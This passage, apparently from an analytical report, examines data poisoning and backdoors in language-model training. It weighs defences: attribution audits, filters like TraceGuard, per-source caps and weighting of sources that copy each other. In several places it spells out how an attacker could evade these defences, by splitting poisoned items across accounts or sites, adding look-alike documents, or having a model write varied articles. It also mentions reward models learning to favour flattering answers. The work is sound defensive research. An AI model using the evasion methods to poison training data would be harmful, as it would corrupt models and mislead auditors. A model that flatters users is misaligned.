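Repetition also makes it harder to find the responsible documents. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught the model each fact. TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time when only one document stated each fact, but when 50 documents did, fewer than 10% of them were among its top 50. For EK-FAC, the figure fell from 70% to 45%.

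Attribution scores can miss a planted phrase partly because the usual training gradient for a token is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to that token. Once the model predicts the phrase with 99.9% confidence, this factor is 0.001, and the phrase adds almost nothing to the scores. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one difficult test with 50 documents per fact, these changes raised the fraction found from 1% to 100%. Plain keyword search also did well, because the invented names were distinctive. For a planted claim about an obscure subject, an auditor should probably try keyword search first.

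Summing scores can also hide effects that cancel. In the arithmetic experiment, worked examples had an average score near zero, but they made up more than twice their expected share of both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When Lee and colleagues deleted all the worked examples for eight passes through the data, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same number of random blocks. An auditor who looked only at the total would therefore have dismissed the most important group in the dataset. This isn't a strict test of summing, because the scores covered only 100 steps and the examples shared the test's format.

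Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) deal with cancellation in *Groups Don't Move as One* by sorting a group's items into clusters with similar effects and estimating a weight for each cluster. This method predicted group effects better than simply adding up the items' individual effects in models up to the size of ResNet-9, though they checked the predictions against a mathematical approximation of retraining.

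### Removing contributors together

The direct solution is to remove all of a contributor's items together and retrain, which measures the contributor's pointwise influence. In the Llama example, this influence is the full 86 points when one account supplied all 60 poisoned items. The method fails if the attacker divides the items among several accounts. With three accounts of 20 items each, removing one leaves 40 poisoned items, and under the Llama formula the success rate falls by only 1.8 points, so each account looks nearly harmless.

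An auditor who suspects a connection can remove the three together. Otherwise, there are too many combinations to try, since even 1,000 contributors form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. The auditor can use attribution scores to look for accounts whose items push the same answer in the same direction, and the scores are more useful for this than as final measurements.

The auditor could also train many models on random subsets of contributors, as Feldman and Zhang did with images. If each model included each account with a probability of 70%, some models would have only one or two of the attacker's three accounts, and each account would have a large effect in those models. On average, the attack's success rate would be about 18 percentage points higher with a given attacker account than without it, ten times the effect of removing that account from the complete data. But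 an attacker who used 60 accounts with one item each would reduce the gap to about 0.25 points, which ordinary variation between training runs could hide.

### Auditing the people who label answers

Preference data suits attribution better than pretraining data, because there is less of it and the developer may know who supplied each label. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for two common biases, a preference for long answers and one for answers that flatter or agree with the user. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 15,000 comparisons after flipping 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers, or 4.2% to favour flattering ones.

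To find the flipped labels, the researchers needed a set of comparisons that showed the opposite of the bias. For length, they used 2,629 comparisons in which the better answer was also short. They then estimated how much each training label had worsened the reward model's performance on that set. A randomly chosen biased label had a more harmful estimated effect than a randomly chosen unbiased one about 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery. The rate for other statistical detectors was about 60%, and chance would be 50%.

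They also tried the method on the original labels. Reviewers judged 47 of the 100 worst-scoring labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. The method is useful for choosing labels to recheck, but it would be a poor basis for penalties, since the reviewers agreed with 38 of the flagged labels and called the other 15 ties.

Scoring 100,000 comparisons took a modest amount of time, about 11 hours to compress the gradients and another 92 seconds to compute the scores. Min and colleagues scored individual labels, not the people who gave them, so a developer would still have to group the labels by person and sum their scores, with all the problems that summing brings.

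Their results also depended on the test comparisons used. As few as 50 were enough to find length bias, but the 80% fell to 62% when the comparisons came from a different dataset. An auditor who had not thought of length would have had no reason to build such a test.

The scores measure disagreement with a chosen standard, not dishonesty. Someone who sincerely prefers long answers gets the same score as someone who pretends to. Removing a principal's ratings also can't show what the principal gained by exaggerating, because the auditor doesn't have their honest ratings for comparison.

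Attribution scores can also help labellers improve. In a simulation by Min and colleagues, a labeller with poor priorities used the scores to bring those priorities closer to an expert's, which raised label accuracy by about 16%. The expert had labelled only 432 comparisons.

### Contributors who try to escape notice

A contributor who knows about the audit could try to mislead it. Yu and colleagues added documents that copied the format of the test questions but contained nothing about the facts being tested. TRAK's success at finding the right documents fell to almost zero, and EK-FAC's also declined. The researchers were testing the methods, not simulating a dishonest contributor, but anyone could supply such documents. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes this weakness in general terms: an item can score highly because it shares some incidental feature with the question.

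Retraining protects innocent contributors from this kind of error, because removing a document that only looks influential won't change the answer. It helps less when an influential document looks unimportant, because the auditor may never choose to remove it.

Attackers can use influence estimates too. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes an earlier attack, Infusion, that used them to decide which training examples to alter. Infusion changed behaviour reliably only in image models, and its effects in language models faded with longer training. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* also notes that influence estimates often poorly match the effects of actually changing a language model's training data, which is a problem for both attackers and auditors.

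Filtering the data before training avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require knowing which answer the attacker wants. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a filter for collections of images with text. They reason that a small poisoned set can succeed only if its items reinforce one another, which should leave traces such as a phrase that recurs beside otherwise unrelated images. The filter ranks items on six such signs and removes those that stand out in several rankings. Across 19 versions of poisoning attacks, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned items and 5.4% of the clean ones. After filtering, 13 of the 19 had an effect of at most 1%.

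Li and colleagues also report that the filter missed poison designed to evade it and removed data even when there was no poison. At the average removal rate of 98.4%, an attacker who plants 20,000 items would still have 320 left in the data. Smaller sets may be harder to detect, since some signs of poisoning depend on repetition across the whole collection.

False alarms matter more if the filter's output is used as evidence against someone. At those averages, in a collection of 10 million items with 250 poisoned ones, the filter would remove 246 poisoned items and about 540,000 clean ones, so only about one in 2,200 removed items would be poisoned. Li and colleagues warn that harmless but unusual items can look suspicious, so a filter like this may also discard some rare facts that a model can learn from only a few documents.

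### An audit that a developer could run

These results suggest using attribution to decide what to remove and retraining to measure the effect. For preference or fine-tuning data, an audit could go as follows.

1. Before training, the developer records who supplied each item. During training, they save the order of the data, the random seeds and regular checkpoints.
2. The auditor chooses the questions and the size of change that would count as a problem. The questions should include a random sample of typical queries, subjects with few contributors, and subjects on which particular contributors have something to gain.
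3. The auditor adds a few harmless invented facts under test accounts, some of them split across several accounts. How many of these the audit later finds gives an estimate of how many real cases it misses.
4. After training, the auditor scores the items on each question with at least two methods, one of which can be keyword search. They look for contributors with many extreme scores in either direction, even if the total is near zero.
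5. The auditor groups contributors whose items resemble one another or push the same answers.
6. The developer retrains without each suspicious group, starting from a checkpoint saved before any of its items appeared. For comparison, they also retrain without the same number of random items, and they repeat both with several seeds.
7. The auditor reports the change in each answer, together with how much the answers varied when the developer removed random items.

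With 20 suspicious groups and three seeds, step 6 takes 60 retraining runs plus the comparisons. That is realistic for fine-tuning a small model or training a reward model, but few developers could afford to pretrain a large model that many times. They could test a smaller model instead, but poisoning experiments have given conflicting results on how influence changes with model size.

The audit could certify that removing a particular group changed a particular answer by a measured amount, under that developer's training method. It could also put a limit on how common large effects are. If a fraction $q$ of typical queries had been affected, the chance that $m$ random ones would all miss them is

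$$(1-q)^m\approx e^{-qm},$$

which is 5% when $q=3/m$. So if the developer removes a group and none of 3,000 random queries shows a large change, the auditor can be 95% confident that the group strongly affected at most 0.1% of typical queries.

Like a limit on averaged influence, that certificate gives little assurance about rare questions or triggers. For a question that makes up one query in 10 million, the auditor would need about 30 million random queries to reach the same confidence, unless they thought to test the question directly. The certificate also covers only the groups that the developer removed, so it can't rule out influence from a set of accounts that nobody had linked together.

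## Capping sources and giving less weight to sources that are not independent

Before training, a developer could limit how much each source contributes, instead of auditing influence afterward. The simplest limit is a cap on each source's share of the data. Other limits are based on a source's share within a topic, or on an estimate of how many sources are independent. All of them require the developer to decide what counts as one source.

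### How developers assemble pretraining data

Dolma 3 is one of the best-documented pretraining datasets. Its developers started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots and discarded nearly all of them (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

| Step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Start | 252.6 billion |
| Rules about length, symbols, repetition, spam and language | 38.8 billion |
| Removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
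| Removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removing long repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Selecting by topic and quality | 3.15 billion |

Deduplication, or removing copies, is already a crude way of counting sources, because a text that appears on a thousand websites enters the dataset once. But it catches only close copies, so a paraphrase counts as new text. The search for repeated passages also ignores any shorter than 500 bytes, or roughly 80 words, and the comments that Graf and colleagues planted averaged fewer than 40 words. Adding document-level deduplication to their filters didn't change how many planted comments survived.

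The Dolma 3 team then sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 quality levels. To choose the topic weights, they trained many 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would do best on a set of tests. The chosen mixture has a far larger share of science and software text than the web does.

The highest-quality pages were repeated, appearing up to seven times in the training data. The number of repeats depends on a page's quality score and topic, not on who wrote it, so 36 poisoned pages in the top quality level could appear 252 times in total. It is unclear whether these repeats would poison a model as effectively as 250 different documents.

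FineWeb, another open dataset, keeps more copies. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes removing near-copies only within each Common Crawl snapshot, so a page that stays online through ten snapshots could enter the data ten times. A smaller version, FineWeb-Edu, keeps only pages that a classifier rates as educational. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a threshold score of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, and a threshold of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion. A false page could pass either threshold if it is well written.

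Neither dataset's pipeline summary mentions a limit on how much text can come from one website. But Common Crawl's crawler avoids overloading servers, so the largest sites tend to be underrepresented. According to a reply in *New to Common Crawl*, an undated thread on the project's mailing list, the crawler also favours well-known sites, seldom visits low-ranking ones and excludes about 350,000 known spam sites. An attacker's newly registered website may therefore never get into the archive.

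The topic classifier for Dolma 3 comes from WebOrganizer, a tool for sorting web pages by topic and format that Wettig, Lo and colleagues built in *Organize the Web* (2025). They considered grouping pages by website but decided this was too fine a division. A sample of 200 billion tokens contained 18,500 websites with more than 1,000 pages each and 14.7 million with fewer.

To test their categories, Wettig and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens. Adjusting the topic weights raised average accuracy on nine tests from 51.6% to 53.7%, and adjusting the format weights as well raised it to 54.6%. Developers can evidently change the mix of topics without making a model worse. But the team chose the weights to improve test scores and did not add poisoned data. Apparently no one has published an experiment that trained a language model with a cap on data from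 each website and measured whether the cap made poisoning harder.

Commercial developers disclose much less. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that most developers supplement Common Crawl with other sources, some of them proprietary. Wettig and colleagues found only a brief mention of reducing "over-represented" data, in Meta's paper on Llama 3. They also cite researchers who inferred the mixture of a model's private training data from how the model splits text into tokens. The leading companies may already limit how much they take from each website, but outsiders have no way to check.

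### What caps would allow

Suppose a developer caps each website at 1% of the documents. Dolma 3's final mix has 3.87 billion documents, so one site could supply 38.7 million, about 155,000 times the 250 that planted the gibberish backdoor. Even in a single monthly crawl, such as Common Crawl's October 2026 release of 2.16 billion pages, 1% is 21.6 million pages.

The cap would also affect no website, because even the largest falls below it. According to Common Crawl's statistics, the largest website in its December 2025 crawl, blogspot.com, supplied 0.89% of the pages, and Wikipedia supplied 0.2%.

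To stop such an attack, the cap would have to be a small fixed number. A limit of 100 documents per website would prevent an attacker with one site from repeating the gibberish attack, which failed with 100 documents. Most honest sites would probably lose nothing, because the February 2026 crawl averaged 57 pages per registered domain, calculated from the totals in *February 2026 Crawl and Web Graphs* (Vaughan, 2026). But Wikipedia would shrink from 4.3 million pages to 100, and the attacker could get around the limit with three websites.

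The limit also depends on what counts as a website. The blogspot.com pages came from 243,824 separate addresses, most of them presumably individual blogs. Treating blogspot.com as one source would make all of those blogs share a limit of 100 pages, but treating each blog as a source would let an attacker get enough poisoned pages into the training data by opening only three blogs.

A second kind of cap limits a source's share within a topic, which comes closer to limiting pointwise influence. If other people have written $n$ documents on a topic and no source may exceed a share $s$, one source can supply at most

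$$k=\frac{s}{1-s}\,n$$

documents. With a 10% cap, that is 1,000 documents where others have written 9,000, and 10 where they have written 90. In the local-share formula, the source's weight in the answer then stays below 10%.

A cap on each source's share of a topic is not useful when only one source covers that topic. That source makes up 100% of the topic's data however little it publishes, so the developer must either delete everything on the topic or waive the cap. A strict 10% cap requires at least ten sources on every topic.

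The topics must also be narrow, and WebOrganizer's are broad. Its "Industrial" category covers manufacturing, mining, agriculture and utilities, so pages about a rare breed of sheep would be a tiny part of it. The average topic in Dolma 3 has about 130 million web documents, so 10% of a topic is about 13 million documents. Narrower topics would not stop a backdoor either, because its trigger can appear in documents about anything. If 250 poisoned documents were spread evenly over 24 topics, each topic would contain about ten. They would stand out only in a category made up of documents containing the trigger, and the developer can't create that category without knowing the trigger.

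A third rule would let a model learn a claim only if a minimum number of independent sources, say three, stated it. The two fake papers on bixonimania would not have met this minimum, because one team wrote both. To apply the rule, a developer would have to recognise the same claim in differently worded documents and remove it if too few independent sources stated it.

The rule would also remove true facts that have only one source, making the model less accurate on rare subjects. If only one local historian recorded when a village bridge was built, the model could not learn the date.

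Even well-known facts can have a single origin. Thousands of pages state a country's population, but nearly all take it from the same census. If copies don't count, the census figure has one source and fails the test. The developer could exempt institutions it trusts, but the protection would then depend more on its choice of institutions than on the number of sources.

### Counting partly independent sources

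Instead of accepting or rejecting sources outright, a developer could give less weight to those that are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose $m$ sources each estimate a quantity, their errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two sources have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right].$$

For fully independent sources, the variance would be $\sigma^2$ divided by their number. The $m$ correlated sources are therefore only as informative as

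$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. This is the effective number of sources.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Effective number when $m=250$ | Limit as $m$ grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | None |
| 0.01 | 72 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a developer gives each document a weight of $m_{\text{eff}}/m$, the group's total weight cannot exceed $1/\rho$, however many documents it publishes. With a correlation of 0.01 or more, the group would count for at most 100 documents, which was too few to plant the gibberish backdoor. This assumes that training on many documents with a low weight has the same effect as training on fewer documents at full weight, which is untested. Other behaviours would need different limits.

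Estimating $\rho$ is difficult. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which estimates how much web text AI has written or edited, says pages from the same site are likely to resemble one another even after accounting for language, length and similar features. But the study had a median of only six pages per site, too few to show much about how any one site differs from the rest. An attacker who puts a page or two on each of many sites would leave just as little evidence.

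### Inferring copying from shared errors

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) addresses a related problem in database research, which is how to find the true value when websites disagree and some of them copy from others. Shared errors are much stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers, because independent sources often agree on the one right answer but seldom give the same wrong answer out of many.

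In one example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Two of the sources copied a third, which was wrong about three of the researchers, so a majority vote got those three wrong. Discounting the copies corrected two of these errors, and giving more weight to accurate sources corrected the last.

To estimate whether two sources are linked, Dong and colleagues compare how likely their entries would be with and without copying. Their result is equivalent to

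$$\text{odds of copying}=\frac{p}{1-p}\left(\frac{c}{1-e}+1-c\right)^{k_t}\left(\frac{cn}{e}+1-c\right)^{k_f}(1-c)^{k_d}.$$

Here $p$ is the prior probability of copying, $c$ is the fraction of entries that a copier copies, $e$ is the error rate of an independent entry, and $n$ is the number of possible wrong answers to each question. The two sources give the same correct answer to $k_t$ questions, the same wrong answer to $k_f$, and different answers to $k_d$.

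The team's test on bookshops used $p=0.2$, $c=0.8$, $e=0.2$ and $n=100$. With these values, each shared correct answer multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each shared error multiplies them by about 400, and each disagreement divides them by 5. If two sources agree on eight correct answers and differ on two, the probability of copying is 4%. If one of the eight shared answers is wrong, it rises to 93%.

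Estimating which sources copied requires knowing which answers are wrong, and finding the right answers requires knowing which sources copied, so the algorithm alternates between the two. It estimates which sources copied, discounts their votes, picks the winning answers and repeats until the results stop changing. For example, if three sources agree and each pair has a 40% chance of being linked, their votes count as 1, 0.68 and 0.46. The total is 2.14, which matches the formula for the effective number when $\rho$ is about 0.2.

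The bookshop test used lists of authors from 877 online shops and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A simple majority vote was right for 71 books. Giving less weight to copied lists raised this to 83, and also accounting for the shops' accuracy and the similarity between lists raised it to 89.

The method is harder to apply to web text, because a developer would first have to turn prose into comparable claims. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) also notes that the method fails when sources copy from a good source, because they then share few errors. That failure happens to protect the census figure, because thousands of accurate copies would look independent.

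### One author with many websites

Dong and colleagues also simulated attackers who add sources that all give the same false answer. They started with 25 honest sources, 20 of which were copiers. If the attackers' sources were complete copies of one another, even 1,000 of them could not overturn any true answer. About 500 were enough when each source copied 80% of its entries and made up the rest, and six were enough when each copied only half.

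Being accurate on other subjects also helped the attackers. If they copied 80% of their entries from a source that was right about everything else, four sources could overturn one true answer, although overturning five true answers took more than 700 sources. The method is therefore good at catching wholesale copying but poor at catching sources that share one false claim and little else. Under the bookshop settings, four disagreements are enough to outweigh one shared error.

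The Pravda network would be fairly easy to catch, because its websites republish the same material. A more careful operator could have a language model write different articles for each site and include the planted claim in all of them.

The next table compares the rules in two cases, both involving an obscure subject that nobody else has written about. In the first, an attacker publishes 250 false documents, and in the second, one honest website publishes a few true ones.

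| Rule | Attacker with one website | Attacker with 250 websites | Honest website |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of all documents | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| At most 10% of the topic | Removes the documents | No effect | Removes the documents |
| At least three independent sources | Removes the claim | Works only if the developer links the sites | Removes the claim |
| Independence weighting | Counts as about 1 source | Counts as 1 to 250, depending on the estimate of $\rho$ | Counts as 1 source |

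An attacker can get around the topic cap and the minimum-source rule by registering more websites. These rules are therefore hardest on people who don't try to get around them, such as an honest historian who has one website and no reason to register more.

A cap on each site would miss comments spread over many sites. To address these, Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages that let anyone post without an account, and comparing successive snapshots to see which pages have gained new comments. Both methods rely on how text could have reached a page, which an attacker may find harder to disguise than wording. They would also reduce the influence of ordinary open forums, which may be the only places that discuss some subjects.

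### Honest groups who agree

People can make the same mistake without copying, for example because they learned from the same outdated textbook. Dong and colleagues allow for this in one version of their method, which treats a common error as weak evidence of copying. If there is only one plausible wrong answer ($n=1$ in the formula), a shared error multiplies the odds of copying by 4.2 instead of 400.

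Preference data has the same problem, because a rater comparing two answers can be wrong in only one way. The 2009 paper's formula assumes more than one possible wrong answer, so applying it here is an extrapolation. If the formula holds, about four shared errors in comparisons would be as informative as one shared error about a book's authors. On a question of values there may be no errors, and the developer can see only that some people agree unusually often.

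Unusual agreement could come from one person with many accounts or from many people with similar lives. Suppose 10,000 nurses rate how an assistant should talk about night shifts, and their shared experience gives their ratings a correlation of 0.01. Independence weighting would count them as 99 people. Two hundred raters with uncorrelated ratings would count as 200 and outweigh the nurses.

Counting the 10,000 nurses as 99 can be reasonable when their ratings are used to estimate a fact, such as how often a drug makes patients drowsy. The nurses may share a blind spot, so their similar reports contain less information than the same number of independent ones. But when the ratings are used to decide how the assistant should treat nurses, each nurse has a separate stake in the answer. The formula doesn't justify discounting those interests, because it measures how accurate an average is.

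For preferences, checking that each account belongs to a different person and then capping each person's contribution therefore makes more sense than giving less weight to people who agree. The checks would stop one person from posing as many, without reducing the influence of real people who share a view. They would reduce privacy, and they would not stop real people from agreeing to exaggerate. Giving less weight to agreement wouldn't reliably stop that either, because an organised group could vary its answers on questions it didn't care about. It would also reduce the influence of patients with a rare disease who gave similar answers honestly.
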